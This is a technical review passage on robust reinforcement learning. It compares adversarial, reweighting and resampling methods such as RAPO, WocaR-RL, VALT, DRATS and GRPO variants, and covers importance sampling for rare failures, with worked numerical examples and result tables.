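$$y=r+\gamma\left[-\frac1\eta\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-\eta V(s'_j)}\right)-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right].$$

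The expression in square brackets is the dual from the one-temperature problem, with an average over $m$ draws replacing the exact average. PPO uses these targets to compute advantages, so an action that might cause a lurch gets a lower advantage than it would in ordinary training.

Kim and Sreenath describe this as steering rollouts towards low returns, but in their published algorithm the rollouts come from the nominal environment. Unlike EWoK, RAPO therefore doesn't make the walker lurch more often in its rollouts, so the walker gets no extra practice at recovering. RAPO can still teach the walker to avoid actions that risk a lurch, but the critic estimates the value of a lurch from few visits.

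Searching from scratch for the right $\eta$ in every state and action is slow. RAPO therefore trains a second network, AdvNet, to predict $\eta$, then uses bisection to adjust the prediction to the KL budget. Small errors in $\eta$ lower the dual only slightly, by an amount that grows with the square of the error, because the dual is flat near its maximum. The bisection is essential because the published loss for AdvNet favors low targets, whereas the correct $\eta$ maximizes the dual. In the three-state example with a budget of 1.67, lowering $\eta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the dual from 4.16 to 2.15. That is lower than any permitted adversary could push the value, so training AdvNet on this loss without the bisection would make the agent too pessimistic.

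A small number of draws has the opposite effect. Kim and Sreenath point out that the sampled formula overestimates the worst-case value on average. Fitting $\eta$ to each batch helps somewhat, because the whole budget can go to stumbles when a batch has no lurches. With ten draws in the three-state example, the average is 6.57 with an exact search for $\eta$ and 7.31 with EWoK's fixed temperature. The correct value is 4.16.

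### Weighting the simulators

RAPO also gives more weight to simulators in which the agent does badly. It takes a sample of recorded states and actions, runs one step from each in all $K$ simulators, and averages the critic's values of the resulting states to get a score $h_k$ for each simulator. The simulators' weights add up to one and are proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is the simulator's ordinary probability and a second KL budget determines $\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, three equally likely simulators with scores of 10, 9 and 6 get weights of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. RAPO draws the next states for the critic's targets from the simulators in these proportions.

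Scoring a simulator on a single step can miss dangers that build up slowly. After one step, a slightly heavier robot might be in almost the same position as a normal one, and the same critic may give both positions similar values. Over a hundred steps, however, the extra weight might overtax the robot's joints, whose torque is limited.

Each simulator is deterministic, so the $m$ draws contain at most $K$ different next states. This may be why the number of simulators mattered more than the number of draws. On Walker2d, the normalised return rose from 0.65 with four simulators to 0.75 with 32. On Hopper, increasing the number of draws from four to 32 raised the return only from 0.74 to 0.77, less than the spread between runs with four draws.

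### How RAPO performed

Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, RARL, and EPOpt, which concentrates on the worst fraction of episodes. They scaled Walker2d's mass, inertia, friction and motor strength from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, one at a time. RAPO performed about as well as PPO between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, it kept higher returns than all the other methods.

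In a harder task, a small drone had to move a load on a cable along a set path. The altered conditions used a heavier load than any in the normal range, a longer cable, and random disturbances up to twice as strong. The table gives the tracking error in successful episodes.

| Method | Crashes, altered conditions | Error, altered conditions (cm) | Error, normal range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
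| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The improvement in tracking is large. The crash rates are less certain, because Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes, which could not produce rates of 12 or 16 per cent. If RAPO did fly 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

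RAPO also used more simulation than its competitors. The comparison on Walker2d gave each method the same number of rollout steps but did not count the next states drawn for the critic. With 16 draws, the simulators take 16 extra steps for every recorded one. Domain randomisation might have narrowed the gap if given the same amount of simulation.

In the ablations, removing either AdvNet or the simulator weights made the agent less robust, and removing both reduced robustness the most. The version without AdvNet still tilted the targets, but it found the temperature by a root search with a limited number of iterations. Its weaker results therefore reflect an inaccurate temperature at least as much as the value of tilting. None of the ablations removed the tilt while keeping the simulator weights.

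### Worst-case critics for false observations

Attacks on observations do not require repeated draws from a simulator. A false observation changes the agent's action but not the effect of that action in the true state, and ordinary transitions already record such effects. A critic that gives the value of every action is therefore enough to calculate how much an attack would lower the agent's expected return.

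Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, use this in WocaR-RL. They first bound the actions that any permitted false observation could trigger, using the same kind of convex relaxation as Advis. Then they train a second critic $\underline Q$ on the stored transitions with the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a'),$$

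where $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions the adversary could cause in the next state. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99, and the agent's usual action in the next state is worth 100. If a false reading could trigger an action worth only 60, the target is 60.4 instead of 100.

Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the worst-case value of the policy. Their policy is deterministic after training, so each false observation leads to one action, and the minimum corresponds to an attack an adversary could carry out. Advis, by contrast, picks a separate worst case for each action after the agent has drawn it. The relaxed bounds may include actions that no false observation could trigger, so the exact solution is a lower bound on the true value.

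The agent then learns to choose actions with high values under both critics. A further penalty makes the policy less sensitive to its inputs, particularly in states where the choice of action matters most. None of this requires extra environment steps.

Weighting one step at a time avoids products of ratios, which can become very large, but it relies on the critic, whose errors feed back through the targets. If every target is one point too low and the discount is 0.99, the critic settles 100 points too low. Such errors are likely because taking the minimum favors actions that the critic undervalues. For continuous actions, WocaR-RL searches for the minimum with 50 gradient steps, and if the search stops too early, the target is too high. The lower bound in the theorem therefore does not automatically hold for the learned critic. An attack may also lead to states that are rare in ordinary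 data, so the critic has had little training on them.

Published results for WocaR-RL vary widely. Liang and colleagues report that its worst-case return on Walker2d was 20 per cent higher than PA-ATLA's, with about half the training samples. The WocaR-RL agent lowered its body to stay stable, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg. Andam and colleagues later recorded a worst return of 185 on the same robot, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports 3,791. Both later tests used an attack budget of 0.05 and 2 million training steps. Andam and colleagues searched through 2,328 attackers, so a stronger attack may account for much of the difference.

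### An adversary computed from the agent's critic

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also introduces VALT, which adapts the idea to off-policy learning with SAC. An adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so one critic can serve both. VALT replaces the strict minimum with a KL penalty for departing from $p$, a uniform distribution over the permitted false observations. The best adversary is then another exponential tilt, this time over observations:

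$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)=\frac{p(\tilde s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}.$$

Here $V(s,\tilde s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ and acting on the observation $\tilde s$, and $\alpha$ is the temperature. One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, uses gradient search to find a single bad observation, gives it a fixed share of the probability, and spreads the rest evenly. In both, the critic learns worst-case values from stored transitions, and the policy then improves against the computed adversary.

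The stored transitions sometimes include data collected while the agent received false observations. Using false observations in about half of data collection generally worked well, but on Ant, using them all the time made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training failed. The stored states also come from older policies, and neither version corrects for the difference between these states and those the current policy would visit under attack.

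The table shows each method's lowest return over all the attacks in the VALT tests.

| Method | Environment steps (millions) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | 10–20 | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PPO with SA-Reg | 5–10 | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| WocaR-RL with PPO | 2–10 | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| SAC | 0.5–3 | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
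| SAC with SA-Reg | 0.5–3 | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| SAC against a trained adversary | 5.5–13 | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 0.5–3 | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 0.5–3 | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

The most useful comparison is between VALT and SAC with a trained adversary, because both use the same base algorithm. VALT did much better on three robots and about equally well on Hopper, with less than a quarter of the environment steps. An adversary computed from a critic can evidently work better than one that learns from its own rollouts, at least when the learned adversary has trouble keeping up with the agent.

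The rest of the table is less favourable to VALT. Plain SAC, without robust training, scored 2,979 on Hopper, so SAC accounts for most of VALT's lead over the PPO methods there. On Walker2d, the SA-Reg penalty alone did better than either version of VALT, and on Ant, PPO with SA-Reg had the highest worst return. Each score comes from 20 episodes with the median agent from several training runs. Combining WocaR-RL with SAC did not work consistently on the four robots, which suggests that worst-case critics are sensitive to the details of the learning algorithm.

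### Weighting states by how often they occur

A learner can also avoid products of ratios by comparing how often each state occurs. The total return depends only on how often the agent visits each state and what it does there, not on the order of the visits. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. With $\pi$ as the behaviour policy and $\pi'$ as the target policy, the return of the target satisfies

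$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi')=\mathbb E\left[\frac{d_{\pi'}(s)}{d_\pi(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\;r(s,a)\right],$$

where the average is over the behaviour policy's states and actions, with later steps discounted. The first fraction is the occupancy ratio. It replaces the product of all the earlier action ratios, so each transition has a weight with only two factors, however late in the episode it comes.

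*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the benefit with an agent that moves around a circle of states. Suppose the behaviour policy steps clockwise 90 per cent of the time and the target policy steps anticlockwise 90 per cent of the time. Each anticlockwise step in the data has a ratio of 9 and each clockwise step a ratio of 1/9, so the second moment is 8.1 for one step and about $10^{91}$ for the product of the ratios over 100 steps. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the occupancy ratio is 1 everywhere and the second moment of the combined weight is 8.1 at any horizon.

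In most problems, the learner has to estimate the occupancy ratio $w(s)$. Liu and colleagues use the fact that arrivals and visits must balance:

$$w(s')d_\pi(s')=(1-\gamma)\rho_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}w(s)d_\pi(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The left side is the share of time that the target policy spends in $s'$. The right side adds up the episodes that start there and the arrivals from other states. $P$ is unknown, but stored transitions are samples from it. One function outputs the ratios, and a second, the discriminator, looks for groups of states where the two sides differ. Training adjusts the ratios until the discriminator finds no large difference. If the discriminator can represent the target policy's true value function, the remaining difference also limits the error in the estimated return.

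This method needs no simulator, but it replaces variance with errors in the learned ratio. It also requires data from every state that the target policy visits. If the target were the worst case, the posture that follows five stumbles would get a weight of about 525, and the estimate would still depend on a few recorded visits.

### Occupancy under the worst dynamics

Liu and colleagues assume that only the policy changes. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to an adversary that changes the dynamics. Even data collected with the policy being evaluated then need occupancy ratios, because the policy visits different states under the adversary's dynamics.

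Their adversary may multiply or divide the probability of each next state by at most $\Lambda$. It lowers the expected value most by multiplying the probabilities of the lowest-valued next states by $\Lambda$, until they cover a fraction $1/(\Lambda+1)$ of ordinary outcomes, and dividing the rest by $\Lambda$. For $\Lambda=4$ in the three-state example, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of all the lurches, all the stumbles and some of the clean landings. The new probabilities are 0.04 for a lurch, 0.36 for a stumble and 0.60 for a clean landing, and the expected value falls from 9.45 to 7.80. No single-step weight exceeds 4, so one lurch cannot dominate the data as it does under exponential tilting.

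Bennett and colleagues estimate the worst-case return of a fixed policy from stored transitions in three stages:

1. They train a critic $q$ for worst-case values, along with a cut-off $b(s,a)$ that separates the bad next states from the rest.
2. They use the cut-off to compute the one-step weights, and learn the worst-case occupancy ratio with a discriminator.
3. They start from the critic's estimate of the return and use the ratio to correct its errors.

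With returns scaled by $1-\gamma$, the final estimate is

$$\hat V=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}[v(s_0)]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(s_i,a_i)\,\big(r_i+\gamma\rho_i-q(s_i,a_i)\big),$$

where $v(s)$ is the average of $q$ over the policy's actions, $w(s,a)$ combines the occupancy and action ratios, and $\rho_i$ is the sampled worst-case value of the next state. If the critic is exact, the terms in the sum average zero. If it isn't, the sum removes much of the error.

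The main benefit is that the errors in the critic and the ratio are multiplied together in the result. If each is off by a tenth, on a suitable scale, together they contribute about a hundredth. Without an adversary, the estimate is correct when either the critic or the ratio is correct. The robust estimate keeps only part of this protection, because the critic also determines which next states count as bad. Its error therefore includes the squares of the errors in the critic and the cut-off, which remain even when the ratio is perfect.

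Bennett and colleagues tested the estimator on a small artificial control problem with one state variable and two actions. They drew 20,000 transitions for each of ten repetitions and measured the mean squared error against the true worst-case value.

| $\Lambda$ | Critic only | Ratio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adversary) | 0.00024 | 0.00272 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.0036 | 0.0032 |
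| 4 | 0.0098 | 0.0139 | 0.0087 |
| 8 | 0.0062 | 0.0526 | 0.0057 |

Without an adversary, combining the two estimates cut the critic's error nearly fiftyfold. With $\Lambda=4$ or 8, the improvement was only about 10 per cent, well within the variation between repetitions. The ratio became much less reliable as the adversary grew stronger, so with a strong adversary the accuracy of the estimate depended mainly on the critic. These tests kept the policy fixed. In training, the critic, the cut-off and the ratio would all need updating each time the policy changed, and the discriminator would have to search for new imbalances.

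## Sampling hard cases more often or weighting them more heavily

Errors in learned critics and occupancy ratios make it hard to compare reweighted data fairly with adversarial data. Multi-task training avoids this problem when the adversary controls only the mix of tasks, because the designer then knows every weight exactly and each episode needs one ratio instead of a product of ratios over all its steps. The designer can run the hard tasks more often, or run all tasks equally often and give the hard ones more weight.

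### Two estimators of the same gradient

Suppose the walker trains on level ground, grass, a slope and stairs, and the softmax target gives these tasks shares $q_i$ of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. Each episode provides a noisy estimate $g$ of the policy gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the return fastest. Target sampling draws task $i$ with probability $q_i$ and uses $g$ as it is. Weighting draws each of the $k$ tasks with probability $1/k$ and multiplies $g$ by $kq_i$. Both methods have the same expected result, $\sum_i q_i\,\mathbb E_i[g]$.

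The noise is different. If $G_i$ is the average squared length of $g$ on task $i$, the second moments are

$$\text{sampling: }\sum_i q_iG_i,\qquad\text{weighting: }\sum_i\frac1k(kq_i)^2G_i=k\sum_i q_i^2G_i.$$

When $G_i$ is the same for every task, weighting gives a second moment $4\times(0.05^2+0.05^2+0.10^2+0.80^2)=2.62$ times as large as sampling does. Single-episode gradients are usually much longer than their average, so the variances differ by about the same factor, and 1,000 weighted episodes estimate the gradient about as precisely as 380 sampled ones. The factor cannot exceed the number of tasks, and equals it only when the target puts all its probability on one task.

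The ordering reverses if the upweighted task's gradients are much less noisy than those of the other tasks. Suppose $G_i$ is 1 on the stairs and 20 on the other three tasks. Target sampling then has a second moment of 4.80, and weighting has 3.76. With the same shares, the two methods have equal second moments when $G_i$ on the other tasks is about 12.6 times its value on the stairs.

If task $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of the samples and is weighted by $q_i/f_i$, the second moment is $\sum_i q_i^2G_i/f_i$, which is smallest when $f_i$ is proportional to $q_i\sqrt{G_i}$. Target sampling is therefore best only if all the tasks are equally noisy. In the reversed example, the best mix has 47 per cent of episodes on the stairs and a second moment of 2.87.

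Gradients this small do occur on hard tasks. A walker that falls at the first stair every time gets almost the same return in every episode, so its gradient estimates are close to zero. They are small because they contain little information, so a small second moment does not mean that the walker is learning to climb.

### How noise changes the outcome of training

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, ask why resampling and reweighting often give different results even though they have the same expected gradient. They trace the difference to noise in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small random batch. This noise can determine which solution training reaches, as well as how quickly it gets there.

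Their example has a single parameter $\theta$ and two groups of data. The first group's loss has its minimum at $\theta=-1$ and is flat for positive $\theta$. The second group's loss has its minimum at $\theta=1$ and is flat for negative $\theta$. The second group makes up 60 per cent of the population, so $\theta=1$ is the better solution, but it makes up only 10 per cent of the data, so samples that favour $\theta=1$ are rare.

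Weighting multiplies each sample from the second group by 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, an update on such a sample multiplies the distance from $\theta=1$ by $1-0.5\times6=-2$, so $\theta$ lands twice as far away on the other side. From a start at 1.1, five of these updates take it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. At −2.2 the second group's loss is flat and the first group pulls $\theta$ towards −1, so it never comes back. If the learner instead draws 60 per cent of its samples from the second group, each of those samples halves the distance and $\theta$ settles at 1.

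An and colleagues call a solution stable if the expected squared distance from it does not grow. Each update multiplies this expected squared distance by $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-2)^2=1.3$ with weighting and by $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5^2=0.55$ with sampling. At $\theta=1$, weighting is stable only for learning rates up to 1/3, while sampling is stable for rates up to 2.

A lower learning rate doesn't fully solve the problem. In a similar example with V-shaped losses, An and colleagues approximate training with small updates as a continuous random process. Under weighting, the variance of the gradient is about 180 times as large near the better minimum as near the worse one, so in the long run $\theta$ leaves the better minimum and stays near the worse one. Under sampling, the variance is about the same near both minima, and $\theta$ spends more time near the better one. These results describe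 very long runs, and with a tiny learning rate, training might end before $\theta$ leaves either minimum.

Both examples use one sample per update, which exaggerates the effect. Averaging two samples lowers the multiplier for weighting from 1.3 to about 0.9, which makes $\theta=1$ stable at the original learning rate, and PPO averages over far more samples. Sampling can still have some advantage with larger batches. An and colleagues trained a classifier on bank-marketing data in batches of 100, with an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. The classifier's probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.952 with sampling, 0.931 with weighting and 0.928 with no correction.

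They also tested off-policy estimates of a policy's value. An agent moves around a ring of 32 states. The target policy steps in each direction half the time, and the behaviour policy prefers one direction. The learner adjusts its estimates after each of 100,000 steps:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+0.1\,w\,\big(r+0.9\,V(s')-V(s)\big).$$

For weighting, $w$ is the target policy's action probability divided by the behaviour policy's. If the behaviour policy steps one way 90 per cent of the time, the rare steps have a weight of 5 and an effective learning rate of 0.5. For sampling, $w$ is 1, and the learner picks a stored transition from the same state, choosing each direction half the time. As the behaviour policy became more lopsided, the errors grew under weighting but stayed close to those of a learner with data from the target policy under sampling. Sampling needed no new data here, because it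 only replayed the rare steps more often.

### DRATS

The multi-task method of Corrado and colleagues is called Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling, or DRATS. It changes how much data the agent collects on each task and gives every episode the same weight:

1. Draw tasks according to the current shares and collect a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate the return gap on each task, on a scale where 0 is the target return and 1 is the level of a random policy.
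3. Move the shares part of the way towards the softmax target, keeping each one above a minimum.
4. Update the policy on the batch with an on-policy algorithm such as PPO.

The third step sets the new shares in proportion to $q_i^{1-\alpha/\eta}(q_i^*)^{\alpha/\eta}$, where $q^*$ is the softmax target, $\eta$ its inverse temperature and $\alpha$ the step size. Changing the shares gradually protects against noisy gaps. If a small batch contains no episodes from a solved task, the algorithm records that task's return as zero, and a large step would make the agent practise a task again that it can already do.

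Corrado and colleagues prove that the largest average gap over $T$ rounds approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The proof assumes that the policy's updates do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

The main tests used MetaWorld, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, in versions with 10 and 50 tasks. DRATS had the highest average return in both, and most of its advantage came from the hardest tasks. In the 10-task version, these were picking up and placing an object, pushing one, and inserting a peg. After 6 million steps, DRATS had passed the final returns of uniform sampling on all three. In the 50-task version, it gave tasks such as disassembly two to three times as large a share of the training data as the other methods did.

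Two of the other methods favoured tasks on which the agent was improving quickly or its critic was inaccurate, and these tended to be easy. Another concentrated on the hardest unsolved tasks and moved on abruptly after solving them, so performance on the solved tasks collapsed and the agent had to relearn them. Corrado and colleagues ran each method on MetaWorld with only one set of hyperparameters because of the computation required, so part of the difference could come from tuning. All these methods adapt sampling, so the MetaWorld results don't show whether sampling beats weighting.

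An appendix experiment compares sampling with weighting by training an agent in four small grid worlds with increasingly long routes to the goal. DRATS draws tasks according to its shares, while the weighted version draws them uniformly and uses the same shares as weights. Over 50 runs each, the weighted version needed much more data than DRATS, and more than uniform training without weights. Corrado and colleagues explain that weighting slows learning on the easy tasks, which would otherwise have helped the agent with the hard ones.

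They also measured the cosine of the angle between each gradient estimate and the true gradient. Reaching a cosine of 0.2 on every task required data in the ratio 1:1.5:2:4, from easiest to hardest, so the hardest task needed 47 per cent of the data, whereas uniform sampling gives it 25 per cent. Weighting the hard task more heavily lengthens its gradient estimate but doesn't make the direction more accurate.

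The size of the difference is less certain. The appendix describes multiplying returns by $q_i$, but a learner that averages over the whole batch must multiply by $4q_i$ to match the expected gradient of DRATS. If the code omits the 4, the weighted version also made smaller updates, unless the optimiser rescaled them. The shares also change with each agent's progress, so the two versions may soon have different targets even though they follow the same rule.

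### When weighting is the better choice

The case for sampling hard cases more often assumes that a hard episode costs about as much as an easy one. Suppose the walker often breaks on the stairs, so that an episode there costs 25 units and any other episode costs 1. With the original shares and equal noise, an episode costs 20.2 units on average under target sampling and 7 under uniform sampling. Uniform sampling with weighting needs 2.62 times as many episodes for the same accuracy, so it costs 18.3 units for each target-sampled episode it replaces, slightly less than target sampling. The two methods cost the same when an episode on the stairs costs about 12 times as much as any other. If falls on the stairs could injure somebody, designers might accept much noisier gradients to avoid those falls.

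Weighting also helps when the target changes faster than new data arrive. Suppose the agent has collected a large batch with 80 per cent of the episodes on the stairs and 10 per cent on the slope, and the target then swaps these two shares. Weights can correct the old batch, but their second moment is now 6.5, compared with 2.62 for a batch with equal numbers from every task. Concentrated sampling therefore works well only while the target stays the same. A minimum share for each task, as in DRATS, limits the increase in the second moment when the target changes.

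With a fixed dataset, designers can still sample hard examples more often by replaying them. If every update used the whole dataset, replaying hard examples more often would have the same effect as weighting them more heavily, apart from chance variation in which examples the learner replays.

### Fixed data in language-model training

Developers of language models also have to choose between sampling and weighting when they train on people's preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the model learns from stored pairs of responses in which one response is marked as better. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) compares weighting and sampling on such data. Both versions prioritise tasks on which the model's loss most exceeds that of a specialist model trained on that task alone.

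Weighting had a higher average benchmark score than sampling in two of three experiments. For helpfulness and coding, it scored 41.75 to sampling's 40.19, and for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness, it scored 54.38 to 53.18. Sampling led by 53.81 to 53.50 for helpfulness and harmlessness. These scores have no error bars, so the differences may be noise. The second-moment formula also predicts that sampling has little advantage when there are so few tasks. If two equally noisy tasks have target shares of 0.6 and 0.4, weighting raises the second moment by only 4 per cent.

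A less balanced mixture gave a clearer result. Its 11 tasks were a safety dataset of 10,000 pairs and ten copies of the same 250 coding pairs. The weighted version drew equally from all 11, so in one pass of 12,500 draws it trained on only about 1,136 safety pairs. At best, 90 per cent of its responses were non-toxic, while the sampling version quickly reached almost 100 per cent. Giving the safety pairs it drew a large weight could not make up for the thousands it missed.

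Sometimes the hard cases have no dataset of their own. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) considers a model whose future users have different preferences from the people who supplied the training data. Developers have no data from these users to sample more often, so with a KL budget, the method uses importance weights to emphasise the training examples that the model currently fits worst. Each weight depends on the example's loss, so the learner must process an example before it can compute the weight. Weighting is convenient here because sampling in the same proportions would require up-to-date losses for the whole dataset.

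### Maths problems whose difficulty changes

Language models can also learn from problems with checkable answers. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other answers. Training uses fresh rollouts, so developers can choose which problems the model attempts and how many times it attempts each.

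In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group problems by the model's recent success rate and test two ways to adapt training. One, Prompt-GDRO, draws problems uniformly but multiplies their advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with the group's recent average loss, up to a cap. Problems change groups as the model improves, and the new weights can apply immediately to answers the model has already produced.

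Rollout-GDRO keeps the average at four answers per problem but gives some groups more than others. In the paper's formulas, a problem's loss is an average over its answers, so extra answers reduce the noise without giving the problem more weight. If $v_b$ measures the noise from a single answer in group $b$, the best number of answers is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, the same square-root rule as for tasks. For example, if two equally common groups have $v_b$ values of 1 and 9, they should get two and six answers per problem, which lowers the variance by 20 per cent compared with four each. Rollout-GDRO learns its allocation from losses and does not calculate this optimum.

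The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct, using the best checkpoint from each training run.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Both methods clearly beat GRPO, and neither is consistently ahead of the other. In a smaller test on maths problems, Prompt-GDRO raised first-attempt accuracy on the worst group from 33.9 to 39.6 per cent. These comparisons show that weighting can work well in a large system, but they do not include a version that draws hard problems more often and weights all problems equally.

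The loss may also be a poor guide to which problems are hard. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out that GRPO's objective can be zero whether the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong. They therefore set task weights using the rewards themselves and each task's rate of improvement. The same property of the objective may help explain why Prompt-GDRO's early weights favoured problems that the model solved more often than the typical problem in its data, which may be good for learning but are not the worst case.

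They use these weights as sampling shares, but if all the answers to a problem get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Suppose two tasks each supply half the problems, but 80 per cent of the first task's problems and 20 per cent of the second's have no effect. The first task then supplies only a fifth of the useful problems. Ramesh and colleagues' method, MT-GRPO, discards the problems that have no effect and draws replacements until the useful ones match the intended shares or it reaches a limit on redrawing. To save time, it initially draws more from tasks with high discard rates, so here it would start by drawing 80 per cent of its problems from the first task.

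On a mixture of mathematics, science questions and pattern puzzles, MT-GRPO was 12.6 percentage points more accurate on the worst task than DAPO, a method that also discards such problems but samples tasks uniformly. MT-GRPO reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25 per cent in 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3 hours. In a test with nine tasks, the settings that most improved accuracy on the worst task lowered average accuracy.

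Replacing the discarded problems also changes the objective. Problems with no effect add zeros to a task's average gradient, so removing them makes the average larger. In the example with two tasks, this multiplies the first task's gradient by 5 and the second's by 1.25, so the first task counts four times as much relative to the second as it would under the original shares. MT-GRPO's lead over DAPO therefore reflects a different objective as well as a different way of sampling.

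## Adversarial rollouts corrected by importance weights

Sampling hard cases more often changes the objective, but importance weights can correct for this. An adversary produces the episodes, and each is weighted by its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the adversary's distribution. The distribution of interest is usually that of normal use, because people want to know, for example, how often a robot will fall or how it performs in the worst 5 per cent of normal episodes.

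Reweighting ordinary data gives rare failures enormous weights. Adversarial data contains many failures, and the inverted ratio gives each one a small weight. In the three-state walking example, the ordinary probability of a lurch is 0.01. Estimating it from 1,000 ordinary landings gives a standard error of 0.0031. If the adversary tilts the probabilities with $\eta=0.5$, lurches make up 43 per cent of landings, each lurch has a weight of 0.023, and the standard error from 1,000 landings falls to 0.0004. Ordinary sampling would need about 74 times as many landings to match that.

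### A proposal with no variance

For a non-negative quantity $f$, the best proposal has no variance at all. The weighted estimate is the same in every batch if $w(x)f(x)$ is the same for every sample. Since $wf$ must average $\mu=\mathbb E_p[f]$, the constant has to be $\mu$, and setting $p(x)f(x)/q(x)=\mu$ gives

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,f(x)}{\mu}.$$

If $f$ is 1 when the walker falls and 0 otherwise, every episode from $q^*$ ends in a fall, and the different kinds of fall occur in the same proportions as they do among ordinary falls. A single episode, multiplied by its importance weight, gives the exact probability of a fall.

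We can't use this proposal directly because its formula contains $\mu$, the number we are trying to estimate. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the set of possible trajectories is also too complicated for a standard family of distributions to describe, and most simulators can't compute a trajectory's probability.

They therefore build the proposal one step at a time. Let $V(s)$ be the ordinary probability that an episode now in state $s$ ends in failure, and let $p(b\mid s)$ be the ordinary probability of a disturbance $b$, such as a push, that leads to the state $s'$. If the disturbance fully determines the next state, the zero-variance proposal chooses it with probability

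$$q^*(b\mid s)=\frac{p(b\mid s)\,V(s')}{V(s)}.$$

Suppose the walker eventually falls after 0.1 per cent of clean landings, 5 per cent of stumbles and all lurches. Then $V(s)$ is 0.0154, and the proposal gives a clean landing a probability of 6 per cent, a stumble 29 per cent and a lurch 65 per cent.

The weight for each step is $V(s)/V(s')$. When these ratios are multiplied along a failing trajectory, everything cancels except $V(s_0)$, so every failing trajectory has the same weight, however long it is. In practice $V$ is a learned estimate, so the cancellation is imperfect. If the ratios are 1 per cent too high at every step of one trajectory and 1 per cent too low at every step of another, the two weights differ by a factor of about 7 after 100 steps. The importance-weighted estimate is still correct on average, as long as the proposal can produce every kind of failure.

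The cross-entropy method approximates $q^*$ without a value function. It searches a family of proposals $q_\theta$ for the member with the smallest KL divergence $D(q^*\|q_\theta)$. The unknown $\mu$ is only a constant factor, so the problem reduces to maximising $\sum_i w_i f(x_i)\log q_\theta(x_i)$ over the samples collected so far, which fits the proposal to the failures among them. If there are no failures yet, the method temporarily counts, for example, the worst tenth of samples as failures and tightens the definition as the proposal improves.

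### Policy gradients for the worst episodes

The same idea can make training for CVaR more efficient. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derive an estimator of the CVaR gradient called GCVaR. With importance weights $w_i$, all equal to 1 for ordinary data, it is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q_\alpha}(R_i-\hat q_\alpha)\,w_i\,d_i,\qquad d_i=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

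where $\hat q_\alpha$ is the estimated cut-off for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The vector $d_i$ is the direction that makes the actions recorded in episode $i$ more likely. Since $R_i-\hat q_\alpha$ is never positive for the episodes that count, the update makes the actions in those episodes less likely, and has the strongest effect on the worst ones.

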